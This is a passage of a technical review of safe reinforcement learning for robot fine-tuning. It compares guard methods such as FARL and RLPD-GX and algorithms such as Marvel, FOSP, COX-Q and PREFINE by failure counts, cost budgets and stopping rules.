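FARL's simulated tests use FailureBench, a set of four Meta-World tasks with added failures that would need human intervention. In Bounded Push, the arm has to push a puck to a target while keeping it inside the workspace. Bounded Soccer sets the same kind of boundary for a rolling ball. In Fragile Push Wall, the arm moves an object to a target behind a wall and fails if the object hits the wall. In Obstructed Push, the arm has to avoid a fragile vase.

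Over one million fine-tuning steps, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure, on average across tasks, than Uni-O4, the unguarded offline-to-online algorithm it builds on. The table shows the number of failure episodes for FARL and two altered versions of it.

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
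| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

One million steps at the physical robot's speed would take about 56 hours. In Bounded Soccer, a person would have to step in about every four minutes, and in Fragile Push Wall about once a minute. The table doesn't give the number of episodes, so these counts can't be converted into failure rates.

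FARL's world model made the most difference in Bounded Soccer, where replacing it with Recovery RL's critic raised the number of failures by 92%. Simulating the next few steps is particularly useful when a ball is rolling. In Obstructed Push, the increase was only 14%, or 260 episodes. FARL's failure count in that task had a standard deviation of 711, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiment replaced only the risk estimate, so it did not test Recovery RL as a whole.

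The planning version samples many action sequences, discards those the world model rates as too risky, and picks the best of the rest. It had more failures than FARL in all four tasks. The recovery demonstrations apparently contain useful manoeuvres that this search did not find.

*Failure-Aware RL* also reports fine-tuning the same pretrained policies with three established safe RL algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO. FARL earned far more reward, with a return of 4,594 in Bounded Push against 421 for the best of the three. But the comparison includes no failure counts for these algorithms, so it doesn't show which method is safer. A policy with a low return might be knocking objects off the table or might hardly be moving. The guard isn't necessarily responsible for the higher return either, because unguarded Uni-O4 earned about as much as FARL in some tasks.

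### Fifty episodes on a real arm

In the physical tests, a Franka Panda arm trained for 50 episodes on each of three tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pushing an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path, and kicking a ball across uneven turf. FARL had 73.1% fewer failed state-action pairs than Uni-O4.

The paper also reports that FARL's return rose by 11.3% from before to after fine-tuning, averaged over the three tasks. By the same calculation, Uni-O4's return rose by 15.0%, but it started lower than FARL's in all three tasks and finished lower in two. Most of the returns had standard deviations of about 80 to 150, larger than most of the differences between the methods. The robot trials therefore support the claim that the guard reduces failures, but not the claim that it speeds up learning.

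### The failures that train the guard

FARL's world model, like FOSP's, needs recorded failures to learn from. For each simulated task, the dataset included 20 demonstrations of the task, 120 demonstrations of recovery and between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions from failed runs. To produce the failures, the researchers ran the pretrained policy with added noise to imitate exploration during fine-tuning. The guard trains on mistakes like those likely to occur during fine-tuning, but the policy has to make many of these mistakes before the guard can be trained.

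If a failing run lasted 100 steps on average, this dataset would contain between 200 and 2,000 failures. If the average reduction of 43.6% applied to Bounded Soccer, the guard would have prevented about 680 failures in that task, so collecting the data could cause more failures than the guard prevents. Using the same guard for several fine-tuning runs would reduce the number of data-collection failures per run, as long as the robot and its surroundings stay similar.

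An operator steered the real robot arm into failures by remote control. The researchers collected 40 to 80 trajectories, and demonstrating the task, recovery and failure took a total of 30 to 60 minutes per task. If they collected that many trajectories for each type of demonstration, the operator staged roughly as many failures as there were training episodes. But the operator can make staged failures gentle and use a cheap object in place of a fragile one.

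Smaller datasets may be enough. Thananjeyan and colleagues normally gave Recovery RL 20,000 recorded transitions for the block-lifting task, but it still performed well with 1,000. They collected violations on purpose, for example by steering a simulated robot towards the nearest obstacle. *SEVI* (2026), a more recent guard for physical robots, trains a recovery policy on 200 teleoperated trajectories from positions close to failure. Such demonstrations can stop short of an accident, but the recovery policy's reward depends on predicted risk, so the method still needs a critic that can distinguish dangerous states from harmless ones.

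### Does replacing actions also help the policy learn?

*Failure-Aware RL* supports its claim of better safety and better performance with a theorem:

improvement with FARL ≥ improvement without it + p_risk · δ · (1 − ε_rec) − O(ε_rec)

Here p_risk is the average probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, and ε_rec is the largest probability that the recovery policy's action is risky. The quantity δ is how much the average advantage of safe actions exceeds that of risky ones. The last term is an error that grows in proportion to ε_rec. If 10% of proposals are risky, δ is 2 and ε_rec is 0.05, the guard adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.95 = 0.19, minus the error term.

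The theorem assumes that δ is positive, which means that safe actions are also better for reward. This is plausible in Bounded Soccer, where a ball that leaves the pitch can't reach the goal, but much less so in HalfCheetah, where running faster earns more reward and also breaks the speed limit. In tasks like HalfCheetah, risky actions can have the higher advantage, and replacing them lowers reward.

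The argument also has a gap when δ is positive, because the recovery policy has to choose a safe action but doesn't have to choose a typical one. For example, in one state, half of the task policy's proposals might be risky pushes with an advantage of −1, a quarter slow pushes with an advantage of 4, and a quarter retreats with an advantage of −2. The safe actions (slow pushes and retreats) have an average advantage of 1, so δ is 2. But a recovery policy that always retreats replaces an advantage of −1 with one of −2. For the stated bound to hold, the recovery policy's actions would also have to be about as rewarding as the average safe action.

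Nor does the theorem predict the number of failures, since it takes the reliability of the recovery policy as given.

### Projecting actions onto a permitted set

Another type of guard replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Cai and colleagues use this approach in RLPD-GX, which they call provably safe in the title of their 2026 conference paper. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with the same abstract, describes the method in detail.

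RLPD-GX requires a rule, g(s, a), that returns 1 if action a is permitted in state s and 0 if it is not. The guard then carries out

a_exec = argmin ‖a′ − a‖², over all actions a′ with g(s, a′) = 1

where a is the action that the policy proposed. If a car may steer anywhere between −10° and 5° and the policy proposes 12°, the guard steers at 5°. A proposal of 3° goes through unchanged.

Projection interferes less than handing control to a recovery policy, but it puts the corrected action at the edge of the permitted range. If the rule permits angles up to 5° but the true safe limit is 4°, every action corrected to 5° is unsafe. The correction can also change abruptly when the permitted set has a gap. With an obstacle straight ahead, the rule might forbid steering angles between −5° and 5°. A proposal of −0.1° then becomes −5°, while a proposal of 0.1° becomes 5°, so a tiny change in the policy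 can send the car round the other side of the obstacle.

The guard also affects the critic's training. An ordinary training target includes the predicted value of the policy's next action, even if the guard would block that action. RLPD-GX leaves forbidden actions out of the target. When Cai and colleagues combined SAC with the same projection but kept the ordinary targets, performance on three Atari video games collapsed midway through training as the critic's errors grew. The time to the first violation remained about as long as with RLPD-GX, so a guard can keep a robot within the rules even when its policy stops learning anything useful.

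### What "provably safe" assumes

By construction, RLPD-GX carries out only actions that the rule permits. Whether those actions are safe depends on the rule, which the method does not provide. An engineer could easily write a rule that caps a motor's speed. A rule that forbids any push that will later send a ball off the table would require a prediction of the ball's motion, which FARL's world model is meant to provide. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) also notes that projection onto a known safe set enforces safety by construction, but that computing the set can be prohibitively difficult.

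*Guardian* proves that the critic's value estimates converge to a single set of values, whatever their starting point, when updates are exact and restricted to permitted actions. These updates are a contraction, which means that each round shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 10 becomes at most 9.9 after one round. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and at least one permitted action in every state. It does not show that a neural network will reach these values or that the rule excludes every harmful action.

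The experiments in *Guardian* use Atari games, with 100,000 steps of interaction per game. Atari actions are joystick commands, and it isn't obvious which permitted command is nearest to a forbidden one. RLPD-GX had the highest average score across 26 games, but game scores don't measure safety, and most of the results that compare guards are also scores. Those results are hard to interpret because in Seaquest, RLPD-GX scored 7,245 in the main comparison but 3,062 in the comparison of guards, where the unguarded version scored 1,894.

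The most direct safety test replayed critical situations in Seaquest. The median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with RLPD-GX, compared with 4,156 for the next best method, which used a learned classifier to block actions. A perfect rule applied at every step would have prevented violations altogether. If the risk were the same at every step, a median of 9,634 would mean about seven violations per 100,000 steps. Because the test took place after training, it doesn't measure how many violations occurred during fine-tuning.

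### Missed dangers and false alarms

A learned guard can fail because it misses a danger or because the recovery policy's replacement action doesn't avert the danger. In a hypothetical run of one million steps, the policy proposes a dangerous action on 1% of steps, or 10,000 times. The guard detects 90% of these, and the recovery policy averts failure in 90% of the detected cases. The guard misses 1,000 dangers and the recovery policy fails to avert another 900, for a total of 1,900 failures.

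A guard that detects two thirds of dangerous actions and prevents failure in two thirds of the cases it detects would reduce failures by about 44%, close to FARL's average reduction in simulation. The FailureBench totals don't separate FARL's missed detections from its failed recoveries.

Thananjeyan and colleagues distinguished violations that Recovery RL's critic failed to detect from those its recovery policy failed to prevent. In most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. They suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor in such cases, but a guard that predicts only a few steps ahead may not give the supervisor enough time to react.

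False alarms reduce reward and waste time. If the guard in the invented run also blocks 5% of the 990,000 harmless proposals, it intervenes unnecessarily 49,500 times, which is 85% of all its interventions. These mistakes are hard to correct because the robot never carries out a blocked action, so it never records that the action was harmless. Lowering the risk threshold catches more dangerous actions but also causes more false alarms. Raising the discount factor, γ_risk, has a similar effect. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that setting it too high spread high risk estimates over so many states that the critic could hardly tell safe states from unsafe ones.

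Fine-tuning can also take the policy into states that the guard's training data didn't cover. FARL simulates the current task policy, so its risk estimates respond when the policy changes, but its frozen world model doesn't become more accurate in those states. *FAITH* (2026) describes a guard that keeps learning from stored experience. The guard retains earlier unsafe and near-boundary transitions so that its safety critic doesn't forget them as the policy improves. Continued learning helps the guard keep up with the policy, but the guard can also get worse while the robot relies on it.

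### When no safe action is left

The assumption that every state has a permitted action fails when a car is still in its lane but heading outwards too fast to stop. A rule that checks only whether the next position is inside the lane would permit full speed until the last moment, when no action would keep the car in the lane and so none would be permitted.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) avoids this by permitting only actions that keep the system in its feasible set, the states from which it can still avoid every later violation. The guard would therefore make the car brake well before the boundary. The guard works only inside this set, so the episode has to start there. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states the same condition for its claim of no violations during training.

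A robot can also leave the feasible set because of events its policy doesn't control. In the Franka task with the moving flower, the person could place the obstacle directly in the arm's path. Wheels can slip, and sensors can report the wrong position. A guard therefore needs a default for when it finds no safe action. The guard in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for a nearby certified action for a fixed number of steps, and if it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. The fallback may still reduce the damage, but it is not guaranteed to prevent a violation from such a state.

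### Removing the guard after training

A low failure count with a guard in place is weak evidence of how the policy would behave alone. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that a policy can come to depend on the guard and perform poorly without it. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) explains that overriding unsafe actions also prevents the policy from learning to avoid them.

Recovery RL's relabelling shows how this could happen. If the policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy always turns the robot away at no loss of reward, the recorded data give it no reason to stop proposing that action. RLPD-GX has a related weakness, because its critic learns from live data only about permitted actions, but the policy update still uses the critic's predictions for forbidden ones. If the critic overestimates a forbidden action, the policy can shift towards it, and no live experience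 will correct the error. FARL may create less dependence because it records the recovery actions themselves, which the task policy can learn to choose. Its published failure counts cover only training with the guard in place, so they don't measure this dependence.

A penalty for each intervention would give the policy a reason to avoid needing the guard. But *Learn With Imagination* points out that a constant penalty ignores how dangerous the proposed action was, and that the size of the correction is an unreliable guide to that danger. A 1° steering correction at the edge of a cliff may prevent a disaster, while a 20° correction in an empty car park may prevent nothing. The paper argues for a cost that measures how each proposed action would affect safety without the guard.

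The simpler solution is to keep the guard. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy that trains and operates behind the same guard can eventually perform as well as one trained to satisfy the safety constraints. The policy doesn't need a safety term in its objective because it trains on the results of the guard's corrections. This guarantee applies to the policy and guard together, and only in the long run, so it doesn't limit how much the guard reduces reward during a short fine-tuning run.

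An engineer who plans to remove the guard can first measure how often the policy still needs it. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues recorded the policy's proposed actions before the guard corrected them and calculated how many broke the rule. A falling rate shows the policy is learning to comply by itself. This check detects only the dangers the guard's rule covers, so the final policy also needs a test in simulation with the guard switched off.

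## What do more live samples buy, and what do they cost?

A guard lowers the risk of each live step, but an engineer still has to decide how many steps to run. Fine-tuning tends to improve the policy less as it goes on, while each new episode can be as risky as the last.

### Budget, reward and excess cost

A fine-tuning run has an interaction budget, incurs some excess cost during training, and produces a policy with a certain reward. A method can do well on any two of these and badly on the third.

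Keeping the pretrained policy uses no live samples and avoids excess cost during fine-tuning, but in BallCircle it means accepting a reward of 166 when fine-tuning could reach 604. In HalfCheetah, the warm start reached a reward of 1,696 after 2,400 live episodes, more than Marvel reached in 12,000, but its cost was nine times the limit. The algorithm by Zuo and colleagues keeps excess violation almost constant and approaches the best safe policy, but halving its bound on average lost reward takes about 64 times as many episodes.

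An engineer can compare methods by fixing two of the quantities. For example, if a robot is available for 500 episodes and can withstand an excess cost of 1,000, the best method is the one that produces the highest reward within both limits.

### Plotting reward against total cost

Papers usually plot reward and cost as separate curves against training steps. Suppose two methods both reach a reward of 500 after 300 live episodes, one at an average cost of 15 per episode and the other at 60. Their reward curves could look identical. Plotting reward against cumulative cost would show the difference, because the first method reaches 500 at a total cost of 4,500 and the second at 18,000.

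Chen and colleagues plot the highest reward reached so far against the total cost incurred. At a given total cost, Marvel had reached a higher reward than the other methods.

This plot counts all cost, including the cost that the limit allows, so a run that stays exactly at a limit of 20 for 1,500 episodes accumulates 30,000 units without exceeding it. The plot also uses the highest reward so far, which never falls, so it would still show 1,696 for the HalfCheetah warm start even though the final policy earned only 974. A method that needs ten times as many episodes as another can have the same curve if each episode incurs a tenth of the cost.

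A better plot would put excess cost on the horizontal axis and count only policies that passed a separate cost test. Marks along the curve could show the number of live episodes.

### Most of Marvel's gain comes early

The table shows Marvel's reward / cost in the four tasks where the policy pretrained with CPQ started under the limit. The last column is the share of the total reward gain that came in the first fifth of the run.

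| Task | Before | After a fifth of the run | At the end | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 580.3 / 19.2 | 603.9 / 19.8 | 95% |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 330.6 / 18.8 | 341.3 / 19.5 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 1,343.6 / 19.2 | 1,544.8 / 20.0 | 86% |
| BallRun | 262 / 3 | 276.0 / 5.8 | 306.6 / 5.5 | 31% |

In BallCircle, reward rose by 414 points over the first 300 episodes and by 24 over the remaining 1,200. If cost averaged 19.5 per episode throughout, training incurred about 14 units of cost per point of reward gained in the first period and about 1,000 in the second. The later gain may be noise, since each reward is an average over only five training runs.

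More training can also lower reward. When Chen and colleagues started from a BEAR-lag policy in BallCircle, Marvel's reward fell from 621 after 300 episodes to 552 after 1,500. In HalfCheetah, the reward of SO2, a comparison method, fell from 1,170 to 559 over the last four fifths of the run.

BallRun is the exception because most of its gain came late. Stopping every run after 300 episodes would have lost little of the improvement in BallCircle but two thirds of it in BallRun. The stopping point therefore has to depend on the run's progress.

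### Budgets in the same units

Comparing budgets between papers requires a common unit, such as live steps. Chen and colleagues state that Marvel collects three live episodes per policy update, but their pseudocode shows only one. Their average of 600 steps per update in BallCircle, where an episode lasts 200 steps, supports three, so the table uses three for all of Marvel's budgets.

| Experiment | Live steps |
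|---|---|
| Marvel, BallRun | 150,000 |
| Marvel, BallCircle, CarCircle and CarRun | 300,000 |
| FOSP, five navigation tasks | 500,000 |
| FARL, simulated robot arm | 1 million |
| SAC-lag in the FSRL library, BallCircle | 1.5 million |
| Marvel, AntCircle | 6 million |
| CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, the same tasks as FOSP | 10 million |
| Marvel, HalfCheetah | 12 million |

Chen and colleagues write that their method needed 120,000 interactions in BallCircle, compared with 1.5 million for the FSRL library. But the run in their results table lasted 500 updates of 600 steps each, or 300,000 steps, so it reduced interactions by a factor of 5, not 12.5. They acknowledge that the library's longer training achieves higher performance.

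Fine-tuning can also take a long time. Marvel's HalfCheetah run is the longest in the table because it has 1,000-step episodes and 4,000 updates. At five actions per second, the speed of FARL's robot arm, a BallCircle run would take 17 hours and a HalfCheetah run would take four weeks.

Cao and colleagues compared FOSP, their world-model method, with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two established algorithms that learned entirely online. FOSP used a twentieth as many live steps as these algorithms, or a fifth as many if we include the 1.5 million live steps that produced its recorded data. (A caption to the learning curves gives 750,000 fine-tuning steps instead of 500,000, which would barely change this comparison.) CPO earned slightly more reward than FOSP in three of the five tasks, but its final costs ranged from 35 to 76, while FOSP's were at most 2.1.

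Any cost that persists also adds up over a longer run. PPO-Lagrangian finished PointGoal1 with a cost of 29 per episode. If every episode had that cost and lasted 1,000 steps, the total over 10 million steps would be 290,000. FOSP's highest recorded cost during fine-tuning on that task was 3.4 per episode, which would total 1,700 if all 500 of its episodes had that cost.

Pretraining probably explains only part of this difference. Cao and colleagues also trained a version of SafeDreamer, which plans with its world model, entirely online for 500,000 steps. Its average reward was 12.9 at a cost of 1.8, compared with 12.5 and 1.0 for the version they pretrained offline and then fine-tuned. World models therefore seem to explain much of the reduction in live steps. The offline stage may have lowered cost, although the two versions also chose their actions differently.

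These results don't show whether Marvel or FOSP is better. Marvel's 604 in BallCircle and FOSP's 21.5 in PointGoal1 are total rewards calculated with different formulas. Marvel's policies receive a few numbers describing the state, while FOSP's receive camera images. Marvel's policies may also incur up to 20 units of cost per episode in pursuit of reward, whereas FOSP aims for none.

### The cost of using the fine-tuned policy

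Fine-tuning can raise the safety cost a policy incurs in later use. In BallCircle, Marvel raised reward per episode from 166 to 604 and cost from 11 to 19.8, just under the limit of 20. Over 1,000 episodes of use, the pretrained policy would incur 11,000 units of cost and the fine-tuned one 19,800. The additional 8,800 units don't count as excess cost because both policies meet the limit.

Whether those units represent more harm overall depends on whether the robot runs for a fixed time or does a fixed amount of work. The fine-tuned policy incurs 80% more cost over a fixed time, but less for the same amount of work. The pretrained policy earns a total reward of 166,000 in 1,000 episodes, at a cost of about 11,000. The fine-tuned policy earns the same reward in about 275 episodes, at a cost of about 5,400.

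The policy also incurs safety cost during fine-tuning, averaging 19.5 per episode. Over 1,500 live episodes, that totals about 29,000, as much as the pretrained policy would incur in 2,700 episodes. Stopping after 300 episodes would reduce the total to about 5,900 and, based on the reported averages, keep 95% of the reward gain.

The case for fine-tuning is weaker when offline training has already worked well. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the BallCircle policy that started with a reward of 446 and a cost of 6. It finished with a reward of 605 and a cost of 20.9, almost the same as the weaker policy. It gained about 11 points of reward for each additional unit of cost per episode, compared with about 50 for the weaker policy.

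The case for more live samples is stronger when the pretrained policy is unsafe. In CarRun, Marvel reduced the cost per episode from 72 to 18.2 with almost no change in reward. Over 1,000 episodes of use, that reduces total cost by 53,800.

### Why fine-tuning uses up the allowance

The CMDP objective does not favor policies whose cost is further below the limit. A policy with a reward of 600 and a cost of 19.9 ranks above one with a reward of 599 and a cost of 2. Because the Lagrange multiplier falls while cost is under the limit, training keeps increasing reward even when this raises cost. Cost stops rising when it reaches the limit or when a higher cost no longer brings more reward. The second case probably explains why Marvel finished BallRun with a cost of only 5.5.

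Chen and colleagues treat unused allowance as a fault when they criticise the "inertia" of the ordinary warm start. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian finished with costs between 25 and 30 in all five tasks, so it also seems to have settled near a limit.

An engineer should therefore set the limit at a cost that would be acceptable in every episode, not just in an emergency, because fine-tuning is likely to reach it. If the pretrained policy's cost of 11 is the most that users will tolerate, the limit should be 11 or lower.

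The Lagrange multiplier gives a rough estimate of how much reward a stricter cost limit would take away. If the value of about 0.65 that worked in BallCircle is correct, lowering the limit by one unit would reduce the best achievable reward by about 0.65, or 0.1% of Marvel's 604. Lowering it from 20 to 11 would then reduce the reward by at least about 6 points. The loss could be much larger if reward falls more steeply at lower costs, as it did in the circling task that Spoor and colleagues plotted.

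### When to stop and when to go back

A stopping rule can use the same three quantities. Before the run, the engineer sets a maximum number of live episodes, a maximum total excess cost and a minimum improvement in reward per block of episodes. The run stops when it reaches either maximum or when reward improves by less than the minimum in a block.

A cap on total excess cost would have stopped the worst warm start quickly. At a cost of 180.5, each HalfCheetah episode adds 160.5 units of excess, so a cap of 2,000 would have stopped the run within 13 episodes of reaching that cost, instead of letting it continue for thousands.

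The engineer can also save a copy of the pretrained policy and return to it when cost rises, but noise in the measured cost can trigger this unnecessarily. Suppose the limit is 20 and a policy has an expected cost of 19.8, with a standard deviation of 8 across episodes. If episode costs are roughly normally distributed, a rule that reverts to the old policy whenever the average of three episodes exceeds the limit would reject this compliant policy about 48% of the time.

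Training with a stricter limit makes the alarm more useful. If the training limit is 15 and the alarm sounds when a ten-episode average exceeds 20, a policy exactly at the training limit triggers it about 2% of the time. The longer average takes seven more episodes to collect, so the alarm reacts more slowly to a real violation. A second alarm for any single episode above, say, 60 would catch sudden failures.

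Going back to the pretrained policy isn't always safe. In CarRun, it would raise cost from 18 to 72. A better fallback is the policy with the highest reward among those that have passed a cost test on fresh episodes. While the fallback policy acts, the critics can keep training on the live data, so the next attempt at fine-tuning can start with better predictions of cost.

### Limiting the cost of exploration

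COX-Q, an off-policy method by Li and colleagues, adds a cost constraint to the optimistic exploration that other off-policy methods use. The constraint limits how much cost each exploratory action is predicted to add, whereas stopping rules limit how long a policy explores.

If the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q uses the direction that raises reward. If the predicted cost is over the limit, it combines the direction that raises reward with the one that lowers cost. It then adjusts the result so that the critics predict neither a lower reward nor a higher cost from the move.

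Next, COX-Q chooses how far to move. For a move that would raise cost from a point within the limit, the step length is

η* = min(η, (d − Q_c) / s)

where η is the normal step length, d the cost limit, Q_c the predicted cost of the current action and s the predicted rise in cost per unit of step length. Suppose d is 10, s is 4 and η is 1. If Q_c is 3, the formula allows the full step, since (10 − 3)/4 is 1.75. If Q_c is 8, it allows half a step, which brings the predicted cost exactly to the limit. If the predicted cost is already over the limit and the move would raise it, the step length is zero. A separate adjustment shortens all steps when recent live episodes have cost too much.

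The critics also must not underestimate cost. Each critic predicts a range of possible totals instead of a single average. COX-Q pools these predictions and discards the lowest ones for cost and the highest for reward.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on simulated robots with a speed limit, where each episode had 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 5. Training cost stayed near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later stages, and the policy's cost in tests was almost zero. COX-Q could use most of the allowed cost for exploration during training and little of it afterwards because an off-policy method can collect data with one policy and deploy another.

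The constraint on exploration made little difference in five navigation tasks with scattered hazards, where the directions for reward and cost rarely conflicted. The critics underestimated cost early in training, which led to violations, and Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation was the main obstacle. They acknowledge that COX-Q does not control training cost effectively while its cost critics are inaccurate.

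That limitation matters for fine-tuning. COX-Q learned from scratch in these experiments, but if it started with a pretrained critic that predicted almost no cost for familiar actions, its formula would allow full steps towards a real hazard. COX-Q would probably need to correct its critics first, as Marvel does, but no experiment has combined the two methods.

### Are fewer accidents later worth more accidents now?

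The driving experiments by Li and colleagues are an unusually clear example of the trade-off between harm during training and harm afterwards. They trained each method for 512,000 steps in three traffic scenarios, then tested it on 2,000 trips per scenario. The table counts collisions and departures from the road for COX-Q and for CAL, an earlier off-policy method with conservative cost estimates. The last column gives the number of trips after training at which COX-Q's lower accident rate would make up for its additional accidents during training.

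| Scenario | CAL, training | COX-Q, training | CAL, test | COX-Q, test | Trips to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 1,665 | 193 | 103 | about 2,700 |
| Intersection | 739 | 1,123 | 24 | 14 | about 77,000 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 1,794 | 36 | 21 | about 16,000 |

At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more accidents than CAL during training, then one fewer for every 200 trips afterwards. Over only 10,000 trips, CAL would have fewer accidents in total, counting those in training. In the overtaking scenario, COX-Q would have the lower total after a few thousand trips.

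These break-even points are rough because Li and colleagues trained each method only once in this experiment. The difference of ten accidents at the intersection could easily be due to chance. The cost limit was also almost zero, so the vehicle counted as over the limit throughout training and the rule for using leftover allowance had little effect. Still, the same calculation would work for any fine-tuning method whose developers publish failure counts for both training and use.

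One tested method avoided accidents partly by making little progress. In the overtaking scenario, a version of ORAC, an earlier optimistic method, had 100 accidents, slightly fewer than COX-Q, but ran out of time on 887 of its 2,000 trips. COX-Q never ran out of time there.

Caution can also increase the number of live samples needed to learn. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) argue in *COP-Q* that treating uncertainty about reward and safety separately can make value estimates too conservative and slow learning down. If each episode carries some risk, slower learning can raise total harm even when individual episodes are safer.

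### Fine-tuning with no live samples

Another way to avoid harm during fine-tuning is to use recorded data for that stage too. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that earns high reward but ignores cost, and make it safer without live interaction. This reverses the usual problem, since the starting policy exceeds the cost threshold in all 12 of their tasks.

PREFINE learns from 100 preferred recordings, which have high reward and low cost, and 20 dispreferred ones, which have high cost. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers of language models use to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. For each state in a preferred recording, PREFINE treats the recorded action as the good one, a⁺, and samples an alternative, a⁻, from the current policy. In a dispreferred recording, the recorded action is a⁻ and the sampled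 one is a⁺. PREFINE then calculates

Δ = log[π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)] − log[π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)]

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. Training minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. At the start, π equals π_ref, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of a⁺ and halving that of a⁻ lowers the loss to 0.22.

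A second term trains the policy to imitate the preferred recordings. Without it, reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps, although cost fell even further.

The sampled action isn't always worse than the preferred one or better than the dispreferred one, so some comparisons train the policy on the wrong ranking. Verma and colleagues measured how often the safety labels in a comparison were contradictory. Over the first 200,000 training steps, the rate fell from about 54% to 38% for a simulated walker but only from 70% to 62% for HalfCheetah.

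Verma and colleagues claim that PREFINE reduces constraint violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92% while retaining expert-level performance. Their per-task results give average reward and cost instead of violation counts, so readers can't use them to confirm that range directly. In the table, a normalised cost of 1 is the threshold.

| Task | Reward | Cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
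| AntVelocity | 0.93 → 0.93 | 8.04 → 0.13 | none |
| CarGoal | 0.44 → 0.38 | 3.69 → 0.30 | −14% |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.99 → 0.86 | 8.01 → 0.15 | −13% |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 → 0.66 | 8.24 → 0.33 | −29% |
| PointGoal | 0.64 → 0.40 | 2.82 → 0.24 | −38% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.94 → 0.62 | 6.34 → 0.36 | −34% |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.93 → 0.75 | 9.81 → 0.03 | −19% |
| BallCircle | 0.89 → 0.71 | 3.73 → 0.35 | −20% |
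| BallRun | 0.95 → 0.41 | 3.88 → 0.41 | −57% |
| CarRun | 0.99 → 0.93 | 1.89 → 0.38 | −6% |
| CarCircle | 0.97 → 0.54 | 4.58 → 1.23 | −44% |
| DroneRun | 0.84 → 0.57 | 6.77 → 0.42 | −32% |

Average cost fell by between 73% and almost 100%, and only CarCircle remained over the threshold. The claim about performance is less convincing, because reward fell in 11 of the 12 tasks, with a median loss of about a quarter.

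Verma and colleagues say they prioritize keeping reward over reducing cost, but the results suggest the opposite. In the 11 tasks where PREFINE met the threshold, it used less than half of the permitted cost. This may be because the threshold only determines which recordings count as safe. No multiplier relaxes the pressure on cost once the policy is within the limit, so the policy can become more cautious than the threshold requires.

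Simple imitation did almost as well as PREFINE in some tasks. In BallCircle, a policy that copied the preferred recordings had a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.70, compared with 0.71 and 0.35 for PREFINE. But in HalfCheetahVelocity, imitation had a reward of only 0.57 and a cost of 4.10.

PREFINE never acts in the environment during training, so its excess cost in that stage is zero. But it can't adapt to changes such as a slippery floor or a robot carrying a heavier load unless someone records new data under those conditions. It also doesn't produce a cost critic, so an engineer would have to train one before continuing with live fine-tuning.

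Live samples are still needed to check the result. Verma and colleagues ran 100 test episodes at each evaluation, which is harmless in a simulator. On a physical robot, each evaluation of a policy with an average cost of 10 per episode would add about 1,000 units of cost.
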